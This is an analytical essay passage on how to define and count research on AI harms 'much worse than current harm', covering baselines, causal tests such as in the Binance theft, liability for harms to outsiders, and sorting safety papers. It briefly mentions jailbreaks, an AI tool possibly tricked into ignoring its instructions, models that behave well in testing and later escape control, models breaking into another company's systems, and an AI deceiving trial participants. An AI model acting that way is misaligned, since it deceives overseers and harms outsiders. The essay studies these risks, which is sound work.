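If the resolution date fixes the baseline, bettors have to forecast accidents as well as research. Someone who correctly expected a surge of papers could lose because one large accident in the last month raised the baseline. If an AI system killed 100 million people in 2029, those deaths would be the baseline in 2030. A 2028 paper that predicted the disaster exactly would then, absurdly, not count, because the harm it predicted would not be much worse than the baseline.

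Using the publication date is probably closest to what researchers mean when they write that a harm would be far worse than anything so far. But it distorts trends. Suppose researchers write 200 papers a year, 120 about harms above $6 trillion and 80 about harms between $1 trillion and $6 trillion. If a worse harm raised the threshold from $1 trillion in 2025 to $6 trillion in 2027, the count would fall from 200 to 120. A journalist could report that research had fallen by 40%, even though researchers were still doing the same work.

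If "current" means current at the date of writing, forecasters know the baseline when they make their forecasts, and papers from different years must meet the same standard. This is the best of the three options for a bet or a repeated survey.

### When current systems are also superhuman

The definition was easier to apply when current systems were clearly below human level. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Andreas Maier (2026) describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. According to the proof, the best possible method for multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. Specialists had worked on the problem for decades, and many expected the exponent to be 2.

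In the same month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which people can solve every environment. The test's organisers, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also verified a score of 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Readers could therefore call current AI superhuman because of the proof, or below human level because of the 70.3%.

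Judges may disagree about whether to count a paper on the dangers of a model already on sale when the count is limited to human-level or superhuman AI. A judge who considers the model human-level would include the paper if the harm was bad enough, while one who considers it merely current would leave it out. Both might also put the model's past accidents in the baseline, since it is certainly current. Because a model can be both current and human-level, a question needs a separate rule for each term. The baseline could cover all AI systems up to a certain date, whatever their abilities, and a test of ability could be used only to decide which papers are about human-level AI.

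### What the incident records contain

Even with a fixed date, someone has to find the worst harm caused by then. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than a thousand cases of harm or near-harm, is an obvious place to look. It includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down because a sensor wrongly showed that it was too high.

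MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so many people would not call it AI. If it counts as AI, the baseline is at least 346 deaths, and a harm a thousand times worse would kill 346,000 people. The crashes also cost Boeing around $20 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees. Anyone who takes the baseline from the database has to decide whether to accept its broad definition of AI.

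The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a graded set of terms in 2024:

- An AI *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.
- An AI *incident* is one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights.
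- A *serious* AI incident involves a death or comparably grave harm.
- An AI *disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources.

"Disaster" is the closest of these to "catastrophe", and applying it requires no baseline. But whether a loss counts as a disaster depends on where it happens. A cyberattack that cost $500 million could overwhelm a small island state but would barely affect Germany.

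The OECD also runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news and uses AI to write the entries. One entry, *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), covers thefts of more than $600 million in cryptocurrency. North Korean groups used AI to make deepfakes, deceive employees and scan software for weaknesses. The entry gives no estimate of how much the thieves would have stolen without AI, so the $600 million is at best an upper limit on the harm that AI added. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

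Some large harms have been examined much more closely. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in January 2021, families were falsely accused after the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check. One of the model's inputs was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. But officials carried out the checks and interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefits because of small errors, and for years the courts agreed. The model therefore influenced which families were harmed, but not how much they had to repay. The scandal counts as a serious incident under the OECD's definition, which includes harm that AI leads to indirectly, but a stricter causal test might exclude it from the baseline.

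The Myanmar army's killing of Rohingya Muslims in 2017 raises the same problem on a much larger scale. The head of a United Nations fact-finding mission said that social media played a determining role in the violence, and Facebook's algorithms helped decide which posts people saw. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, estimated that at least 6,700 Rohingya died violently in the first month. If AI's part in this is enough for the deaths to count as harm it caused, a harm a thousand times worse would have to kill at least 6.7 million people, so a pandemic that killed five million would no longer count as a catastrophe.

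Counting stock market losses could make the definition useless. In January 2025, technology shares lost roughly $1 trillion in value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. A thousand times that is $1 quadrillion, more than all the wealth in the world, so no purely financial harm could qualify. A baseline needs to exclude swings in share prices, as the Manifold question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* generally does.

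### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, calls it the biggest cryptocurrency hack in history. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, though North Korea denies it.

Binance published its first account of the investigation on 3 November. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer who worked on the company's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew the engineer's role and who else worked on the wallets.

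In September they approached a colleague, an engineer who was looking for a new job. Posing as staff of a fake company, they held several interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. They then asked the engineer to download a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October the attackers used this second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more machines. One belonged to the engineer they had targeted in June and held an access token that let them install programs on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used the token to run a script that got the company's signing service to approve transfers. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP in the first four minutes, and the last theft came nearly four hours after the first.

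Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* points out that the AI tool appears only in the events of 20 October, and that Binance has not explained how the attackers used it. The tool may have given them access they could not otherwise have got, or only saved them a few hours' work. Makhana Mornings' *Binance incident report* (2026) notes that the company's account does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft. The investigation is continuing, and an independent review is to follow.

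The size of the loss is also uncertain. Binance puts the stolen assets at $6.34 billion, of which about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. If the company recovers all of that, the loss will be about $3.5 billion. In its *Security Incident Update*, Binance promised to cover customers' losses, which shifts the loss to the company but doesn't reduce it. If the threshold for catastrophe is a thousand times the loss, using $6.34 billion instead of $3.5 billion raises the threshold by almost $3 trillion.

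People have also drawn different conclusions about AI's part in the theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI was making hacking "so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thought the theft was new because the victim had AI, not because the attackers did. He said of the other steps that "none of it required a model" (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Both could be right, because AI can make hacking easier in general without having made much difference to this theft.

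### Did AI cause the loss?

The answer depends on the causal test. The table applies four tests to the Binance theft, based on the facts known so far. It ignores the deadlines and thresholds in the questions that use these tests.

| Causal test | A harm counts if | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|
| "But for" | It would not have happened without AI | Probably not, but the facts are missing |
| Material contribution | AI played an important part | Probably yes |
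| Direct result | It followed from the AI's own decisions or actions | Probably not |
| Malfunction only | The AI behaved in a way its operators did not expect | No, on present evidence |

lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, a question on Metaculus, uses a version of the "but for" test. An event counts if it would not have occurred, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the "substantial involvement of AI" in the year before it. The two uses of the word "substantial" and "extremely" make this a demanding standard. The FBI also blamed TraderTraitor for the theft of about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and nobody has suggested that a hijacked AI tool was needed for that. A large theft from Binance was therefore probably not extremely unlikely without one.

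Nobody knows the attackers' real chances of success with or without the AI tool, but suppose they were 60% with it and 45% without it. Out of 100 attempts with the tool, 60 would succeed and 45 of those would have succeeded anyway, so AI would have made the difference in 15 of the 60, or a quarter. The theft would fail lbiii's test, since a 45% chance is far from extremely unlikely. A rule that divided the blame could add a quarter of the loss, about $1.6 billion, to the baseline.

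A looser "but for" test would count almost any harm as caused by AI, even a car crash on the way to an AI conference. In the headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, Landymore (2026) blames employees for "vibe coding", which means getting an AI to write software from a description in ordinary language. The engineer who downloaded the infected program in June had been searching for an AI coding tool. Without such tools, there would have been no search and perhaps no theft, so under the looser test AI would have caused the loss even if the attackers had never touched Binance's internal tool.

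A test of material contribution avoids guessing what would have happened otherwise. California's SB 53 uses such a test, and a 2023 Metaculus question comes close to it. The question was whether a major cyberattack that "uses LLMs in some important way" (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots) would occur before 2025. The question resolved as no, but the Binance theft would probably have met its wording if the internal tool was built on an LLM, since the attackers used that tool to reach the computer that held the token.

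This test will become weaker as companies put AI into all their software. If nearly every cyberattack passes through an AI tool at some point, judges who interpret "important" loosely will add every large theft to the baseline. The worst harm from AI would then be little different from the worst harm from any cyberattack.

The Manifold question that excludes share prices has a narrower rule. The incident must be a "direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output" and must not have been possible without AI. A crash by an AI pilot would count, as would the collapse of a building that an AI had designed, but a disaster in which people merely used AI as a tool would not. Binance lost more than six times the question's $1 billion threshold, but people planned the theft, so it probably doesn't count. Traders at one point put the chance of a qualifying incident by the end of 2026 at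 34%.

Many cases fall between an AI that acts for itself and an AI that serves as a tool. Under *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, an incident counts if a person simply tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it. It does not count if terrorists use ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb that they could have built from a manual, but it would if ChatGPT helped them build a new and much more powerful kind of bomb. The question's creator gave the bomb example in a comment, and rejected resolving in-between cases to a precise percentage as too subjective. The rules instead allow the creator to cancel the question in such cases.

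Another version of the test depends on blame. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* copies a question by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, in which AI must be the "primary cause" of the harm. Carlini suggests asking who is legally or morally at fault. If an AI designs a bridge that collapses, the AI is the primary cause unless an engineer reviewed and approved the design, in which case the engineer is. The thieves were plainly at fault for the Binance theft, so AI was not its primary cause. But the rule could also exclude a disaster from the baseline because an overworked engineer had approved the AI's work.

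Some question writers leave the causal judgement to investigators and journalists. Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* requires an official report or a major news organisation to name an AI system as a primary cause. It excludes the diffuse effects of recommendation algorithms unless an investigation ties a specific death toll mainly to them, so the killings in Myanmar would probably not count. But a fleet of self-driving cars would count as a disaster once it had killed 1,000 people, even if it was safer than human drivers and had saved 5,000 lives.

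dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, used a similar rule, under which people had to attribute the disaster widely to an AI cyberattack. That question resolved as no in January 2025. The Binance theft would not meet either standard at present, even if both covered thefts, because most reports blame North Korean hackers. Rules like these are easy to apply, but they measure what people say about an event. If reporters start to mention AI in every story about hacking, more events will qualify whether or not AI is doing more harm.

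The malfunction test is the strictest. The Metaculus question about an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" requires an AI system to behave unexpectedly, which excludes disasters that someone ordered an AI to cause and disasters that resulted from people failing to supervise it. As far as anyone outside Binance knows, its AI tool did what it was designed to do, but for people who should not have had access to it. If the attackers tricked the tool into ignoring its instructions, a judge would have to decide whether that counts as a malfunction.

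*Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, a Manifold question about a million deaths, goes further by requiring that the AI's operators could not reasonably have predicted its actions. It also excludes incidents where the operators knew of the risk and ignored it. The more successfully researchers publicise a danger, the harder it becomes for operators to say that they could not have predicted it, so a disaster that everyone had been warned about would not qualify.

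Material contribution is the best of these tests for counting research. When a terrorist uses AI to make a pathogen, the AI is working as intended, so a malfunction test would leave out research on engineered pandemics. A direct-result test would leave out much of it too. Material contribution is a looser test, so it raises the baseline of harm from current systems, which would then include the Binance theft and perhaps the killings in Myanmar.

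The same test also has to apply to both the baseline and the papers. Otherwise, someone who wanted a high count could apply the malfunction test to past harms, which would exclude the theft and lower the baseline. They could then apply the material contribution test to future harms, which would let in every paper on AI-assisted theft above that lower baseline. Someone who wanted a low count could swap the two tests.

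### Ways to repair the baseline

The simplest solution is to fix the date. A question could refer to the worst harm that AI systems had caused by 31 December 2026, however long it stays open. People would still have to agree on what that harm was, and new facts could change the answer later. If Binance's final report in 2027 showed that the AI tool had been essential, the baseline for 2026 might rise after people had placed their bets. The question should therefore use only what was public on the chosen date, even if it later proves wrong. A fixed baseline could also become outdated, because people may have lived through far worse accidents by 2040, and a harm that looked extraordinary in 2026 might then seem fairly ordinary.

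If the rule is that a harm must be much worse than a named event, such as the Binance theft, nobody has to decide whether AI caused that event, because it only serves as a measure of size. Most readers of a paper would also find a known event easier to imagine than an abstract "worst harm". But one event cannot represent every kind of harm. It is hard to say how much stolen money is as bad as a wrongful accusation of fraud, so a question that covers deaths, money and lost rights would need an event for each. The question would also have to state the size of each event, since the $6.3 billion Binance loss could fall to $3.5 billion if Binance recovers the frozen assets.

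Stating a multiple, such as a thousand, removes the vagueness of "much", but it multiplies any error in the baseline. An error of $1 billion in the worst loss so far changes the threshold by $1 trillion. If the baseline is fixed, the multiple amounts to a numerical threshold. A thousand times the Binance theft is $6.3 trillion, about 5% of the world's annual output. The question might as well state that sum, except for harms without a price.

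This rule combines the three repairs: "A harm is much worse than current harm if most people would rather see the most similar comparison event happen a thousand times than see that harm happen once. The comparison events are the theft of $6.3 billion from Binance in 2026, the deaths of 346 people in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, each as publicly documented on 31 December 2026. Their inclusion does not imply that AI caused any of them."

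The bar would then be $6.3 trillion in financial losses or 346,000 deaths. That is about $18 million per death, close to the $20 million per casualty implied by California's law. Judges would still have to choose the most similar event when a harm was of several kinds, such as a cyberattack that closed hospitals and emptied bank accounts. They would also have to guess what most people would prefer, and two bettors who disagreed about the Dutch scandal would have no figure to settle their disagreement. The rule is also much longer than "much worse than any harm from current AI systems", and if a survey used it, some respondents would probably quit before reaching the question.

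## Whether harm must reach people who neither built nor used the system

The comparative definition leaves out harm confined to developers and users because they can weigh the risks they take, while outsiders cannot refuse the risks imposed on them.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, gave an everyday version of this argument in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024). Someone deciding whether to drive, walk or cycle to work compares the cost, the time and the effect on their health, and we generally trust them to choose sensibly. But if they drive, other people who had no say in the choice breathe the exhaust.

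Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction a negative externality, and the price doesn't reflect it. Suppose a developer expects a $50 million profit from a new model that has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident. The average loss is $100 million. If customers would bear that loss and knew about it, they would pay about $100 million less for the model, and the developer would have to make it safer or give it up. If strangers would bear it, the price would stay the same, and the developer would still make $50 million while imposing an average loss of $100 million on other people.

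### Losses that nobody can pay

One remedy is to make developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to protect strangers as well as customers. Weil (2024) supports this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* but argues that existing American law fails to deter the largest harms. Victims usually have to prove that the developer was careless. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, they can't do so by arguing that a reasonable company would not have built the system at all.

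Even victims who win in court can't collect more than the company and its insurers have. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths, while a million deaths would come to $10 trillion. Suppose a developer and its insurer could together pay $100 billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a million people. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the expected payment is only $100 million. A $1 billion safety measure that removed the risk would prevent ten times its cost in expected harm, yet the company would lose money by adopting it.

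Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. The harm from such a disaster would exceed what could be paid however unlikely the disaster is, but someone who thinks these disasters extremely unlikely would disagree that they account for most of the expected harm.

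Insurers can't close this gap at present. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) explain that insurers have no stable record of past losses to set prices from, and that one disaster could exceed any single insurer's capital. They propose catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return, but investors lose their money if a specified AI disaster happens. They estimate the market could start at up to $500 million and grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, though $5 billion is a two-thousandth of the cost of a million deaths.

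Weil's solution is to charge companies for disasters that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks 100 people into taking part, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, so the company would pay for the larger risk while it still had money.

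*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional, and that small harms that reliably accompany enormous risks may be hard to find. Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if near misses are rare. The scheme could also encourage companies to prevent the near misses without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. Ramakrishnan (2026) considers liability after the event inadequate on its own, and wants government or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating the risks properly.

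Despite these doubts about the remedy, the problem remains, and it is a good reason to single out harms that are very large and also reach outsiders. A court can order compensation for one injured pedestrian, but nobody could compensate a million. Defining a catastrophe as any harm too large to insure, however, would make the meaning of "catastrophic" depend on the state of the insurance market. Weil's original paper put the limit at $1 trillion, while *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as an amount that insurers could mostly or entirely cover.

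### Outsiders whom current systems already harm

The reach clause can't separate present harm from catastrophe by itself, because current AI systems already harm outsiders, for example through fake sexual images. In December 2025 the chatbot Grok began letting all its users generate and edit images, according to a lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, developed Grok.

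Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The higher figure covers a longer period and also counts images of men and children.

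*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit concerning three teenagers in Tennessee. Abusers allegedly used Grok to turn one teenager's yearbook and homecoming photos into illegal sexual material. A teenager can hardly avoid that risk by not using Grok. Virginia and Oregon have also sued under consumer protection laws, alleging that Musk's companies misled the public about their safeguards. The company replied that such images have no place in Grok and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

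Pedestrians hit by self-driving cars are outsiders too. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, and that the human operator was looking at a phone.

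More recent cases involve cars that the public can ride in or buy. In January 2026 a Waymo car with no safety operator struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to a notice from the road-safety regulator NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). That October a Tesla, reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode, killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a Californian motorway (Barmann, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*, 2026).

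The size clause already excludes all of these cases. The only additional harms the reach clause excludes are very large ones that fall entirely on developers and users, so the case for keeping it depends on whether those harms should be excluded.

### A million dead users

More than a billion people now use AI. If a chatbot with a billion users gave subtly wrong advice about medicines and one user in a thousand died as a result, a million people would die. The harm would still fail the reach clause if only users died, whereas a virus that killed as many people would pass.

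The reasons for the clause don't justify this difference. Users couldn't have weighed this risk, because nobody would have known about it. The price of the chatbot would not have reflected the danger either. Weil's point about payment applies equally to users, since a million deaths would bankrupt the developer whoever the victims were. The experts in the MIT-led survey expected both users and the general public to suffer most of the harm from AI and have little power to reduce it, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

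Some users may be unable to weigh a risk even if they have heard of it. Reti and Weil mention seven families who sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. A person having a psychotic episode can't calmly compare risks the way a commuter compares driving with cycling.

A million deaths among a system's builders and users would also hurt outsiders, because the dead would leave behind children, colleagues and overwhelmed hospitals. The clause would have to count these effects to include such a disaster, but it would then exclude almost nothing, since even one user's death leaves a grieving family.

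### Who counts as a user?

The definition is also unclear about some people who are connected to the system but didn't choose it. For example, a bank might use an AI system to decide on loans without telling applicants. The bank is the user, so an applicant whom the system wrongly rejects is an outsider, even though they chose to deal with the bank. This fits the purpose of the clause, because the applicant had no chance to weigh the risk. If the bank does tell applicants, those who object can go elsewhere only if some other bank doesn't use the same system.

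The people in Weil's imaginary drug trial are outsiders for a similar reason. They agreed to take the drug, but only because the AI system had deceived or coerced them.

Children of users are harder to classify. A baby who gets the wrong dose of medicine because a parent trusted a chatbot is plainly an outsider. A ten-year-old who talks to a chatbot every evening is literally a user, but a child of that age can't judge the risk, and the parents may not know about it, so it makes more sense to treat the ten-year-old as an outsider too.

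Employees have some choice about which AI systems they work with, though often not much. A nurse whose hospital requires the use of an AI system can object or resign, and dangerous jobs sometimes pay more. A warehouse worker crushed by an AI-controlled robot may never have operated the robot or known how it worked. A simple rule would count staff who operate a system as users and their colleagues as outsiders. This is somewhat unfair to the nurse, who would count as a user despite having little choice, but the alternative is to ask how freely each person took the job.

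A model that only its developer uses can still harm outsiders. Uber developed and operated the car that killed a woman in Tempe who had no part in either. Hugging Face was also an outsider when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. The clause is about who is harmed, so it doesn't matter whether the model was on sale. If a model destroyed its developer's own data, the shareholders would lose money too, but it would be odd to call them outsiders because they own the company and share in its profits.

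### Three readings of the clause

People who agree on who the outsiders are could still read the clause as requiring that a harm reach some outsiders, fall mostly on outsiders, or be able to spread without limit.

Requiring harm to "some outsiders", people who neither built nor used the system, is the easiest option to apply, but a single victim is enough to satisfy it. If a chatbot's bad advice killed a million users, the harm would meet this requirement only if it also reached someone who hadn't built or used the chatbot. Nearly every disaster of that size would reach at least one such person, so the requirement would exclude almost none of them.

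Requiring the victims to be "mostly outsiders" has a stranger result. Suppose a faulty update to self-driving cars killed 600,000 pedestrians and 400,000 passengers. The harm would qualify, because most of the dead were outsiders. If the update killed the same number of pedestrians but 700,000 passengers, the harm would not qualify, even though 300,000 more people had died. Tobacco, for example, kills more than seven million people a year, including over a million non-smokers who breathe other people's smoke. It would be perverse to ignore the non-smokers' deaths because even more smokers died.

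Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses a similar distinction. Chin calls the reach of a risk "internalized" if the consequences fall predominantly on those directly involved in the chain of activity, and "externalized" if they extend further. But Chin classes biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as internalized, and only environmental and geopolitical risks as externalized. Perhaps the victims of a biological attack count as directly involved because the weapon harms them without any intermediate step. A bet that counted only risks Chin labels externalized would exclude engineered pandemics and include the carbon emissions of data centres.

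A harm that can spread without limit is closer to what many people fear. Nobody can escape a pandemic by refusing to buy the product that caused it, and the same would be true of an AI system that kept copying itself to new computers. But this reading excludes the faulty cars, which could kill only people in or near them, and the destruction of a single city. "Without limit" also can't be literally true, since even a pandemic is limited by the number of people it can infect.

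The table applies the three readings to these cases, along with a stricter version of "some outsiders" in which outsiders' deaths alone must reach the bar. The bar is 346,000 deaths, the figure based on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

| Imagined harm | Some outsiders | Mostly outsiders | Able to spread without limit | Enough outsiders without counting users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice kills a million users and one baby | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
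| Faulty cars kill 600,000 pedestrians and 400,000 passengers | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Faulty cars kill 600,000 pedestrians and 700,000 passengers | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| An engineered virus kills five million people, nearly all outsiders | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The stricter version of "some outsiders" best serves the clause's purpose. It covers people who had no choice, and their deaths count however many users also die. But it still excludes the million users who died from bad advice, even though they had no more chance to refuse the risk than the pedestrians did.

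The remedy is to base the clause on who accepted the risk, not merely on who used the system. It could read: "The harm to people who did not knowingly accept the risk must alone be much worse than current harm. Agreeing to a product's terms of use does not count as knowingly accepting a risk." The harm to the million users would then count, because the fault in the chatbot was hidden from them.

If the developer had announced the fault and people had gone on using the chatbot, their deaths would not count. Excluding them is harder to defend if they depended on the chatbot or their employers required them to use it. Judges would have to decide whether such people had really accepted the risk, which is harder than checking whether they had an account.

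## Whether research can be sorted and counted by the definition

Even after the parties to a bet have agreed on every clause, someone has to read papers and decide which ones count. Several groups have counted AI safety papers. None used the comparative definition, but they ran into most of the problems that anyone using it would face.

### Papers, people, money and computing power

Papers are the easiest thing to count, because they are public and anyone can check the total later. But they represent very different amounts of work. One may be a student's summer project and another may be two years' work by thirty people.

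Companies also choose what to publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, and found that safety's share of Anthropic's posts was falling. Readers replied that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website, which Finke had not searched, and that these companies rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable. If a company has 20 safety projects and 80 others, and publishes 15 of each, safety makes up half of its published projects but only a fifth of all its projects.

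The number of researchers depends heavily on how many papers someone must have written to be counted. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in AI safety and in AI ethics, the field that deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They found 9,634 people whose papers matched only safety keywords. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one of the papers in the study, so leaving out people with just one would lower the count by 87%.

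Unless the parties to a bet can get audited figures, they are better off counting papers than money, though money is arguably a better measure of effort. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. But outsiders can't see a company's accounts, and the company decides how to classify each project. Computing power has the same drawback. Training a chatbot on human ratings makes it less offensive and also more useful, so a company could describe the whole training run as safety work.

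### Motive, content and likely use

A paper might count because of why its authors wrote it, what it is about, or what other people could do with it.

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* selects papers by motive. It covers research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), roughly, AI that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It excludes papers whose authors would probably have written them even without any concern about TAI safety. A paper doesn't have to mention TAI to be included, because some authors leave it out for the sake of appearances. Without the motive test, the database would have had to include every paper on topics such as adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system. Many of those papers are relevant to TAI, but their authors had other reasons for writing them.

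Riedel and Deibel concede that judging motive is subjective. A reader has to guess what a paper's authors would have done if nobody had worried about TAI, and may end up relying on where they work. The reader could then classify two nearly identical papers differently because one came from a safety institute and the other from a car manufacturer.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in AI research, decides which papers to count by their content. A paper must be mainly about how to make AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects once they are in use. A short statement about social impact in an otherwise unrelated paper is not enough. Readers can check whether a paper qualifies from its text, which makes this a better rule for a bet. But ETO also requires the side effects to follow directly from what an AI system does, so it excludes, for example, a paper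 on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise some governments. This requirement would leave out much of the research on catastrophes that build up from many smaller harms.

The broadest test sorts research by its likely use. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked for research that could help companies develop AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This test can include a paper that never mentions a disaster, but it is hard to know where to stop, because even a faster chip would speed up safety research along with everything else.

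### Four kinds of paper

Under the comparative definition, the harm must come from human-level or superhuman AI, be much worse than the baseline, and reach outsiders. These criteria are much easier to apply to some kinds of paper than to others.

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. A paper might identify the parts of a small language model that handle plural nouns. Such a paper describes no harm, so there is nothing to compare with the baseline. But the same method might one day reveal what a superhuman system was planning, and the paper would then count because of how it was used. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which used language models to sort conference papers and then counted them, treats general insights into how models reason as safety research, even when they come from toy models. It puts explanations for people affected by an AI system's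 decision under ethics.

Jailbreak defences stop users from tricking a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions. Whether a paper on them counts depends on what the users ask for. A paper that tests its defence on requests for insults doesn't count, because the harm is far too small. With requests for help making a pathogen, the harm could be large enough and would reach outsiders, though readers might disagree about whether the chatbot was human-level. Some definitions of safety would leave out both papers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), for example, covers work meant to prevent large unintended harm from future systems and excludes misuse.

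A study of bias in hiring tools might test whether software that ranks job applicants disadvantages women. Rejected applicants are outsiders, but the harm is already part of the baseline, and the software is usually far below human level. Roytburg and Miller give a study of gender bias in hiring algorithms as an example of an ethics paper, while ETO counts work on unwanted bias as safety research.

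Silva objects to this kind of sorting, arguing that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed and not on how severe the harm is. Of the 2,182 safety papers in the count, eight mention race and none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the sorting rules put most research on bias under ethics. The wording of the abstracts, which Silva recorded separately, is better evidence. Only three of the 254 papers that focus on race describe racial harm in the language of safety. This shows how researchers use the word "safety", but it doesn't settle whether the harm is catastrophic. Someone who thinks that discrimination in health care, policing and work already adds up to a catastrophe would have to reject the baseline itself.

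Tests for deceptive behaviour check whether a model hides its actions from the people who oversee it. A paper on such tests meets all three clauses if it addresses the risk that a superhuman system could behave well during testing and later escape control. A paper on whether a shopping assistant invents discounts does not meet them, even if the researchers used the same model and similar methods.

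| Kind of paper | Counts by motive | Counts by content | Counts by likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of a small model | Only if the authors were worried about far more capable AI | No, if it describes no harm | Probably |
| Jailbreak defence | Sometimes | Only if it concerns a very large harm and a human-level system | Often |
| Bias in hiring tools | Rarely | No | Rarely |
| Tests for deceptive behaviour | Often | Yes, if the concern is loss of control over superhuman AI | Usually |

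Content is the best basis for a bet because people can apply it years later without knowing the authors. But content alone excludes too much interpretability research. This rule would let some of it in: "A paper counts if it explains how its main results would help people predict, measure or prevent a harm that meets the definition, and if the results bear directly on that harm." The paper on plural nouns would count only if it explained the connection and had results to support it. The rule will miss some useful work, so whoever publishes the count could also give a larger figure based on likely use.

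### What the existing counts found

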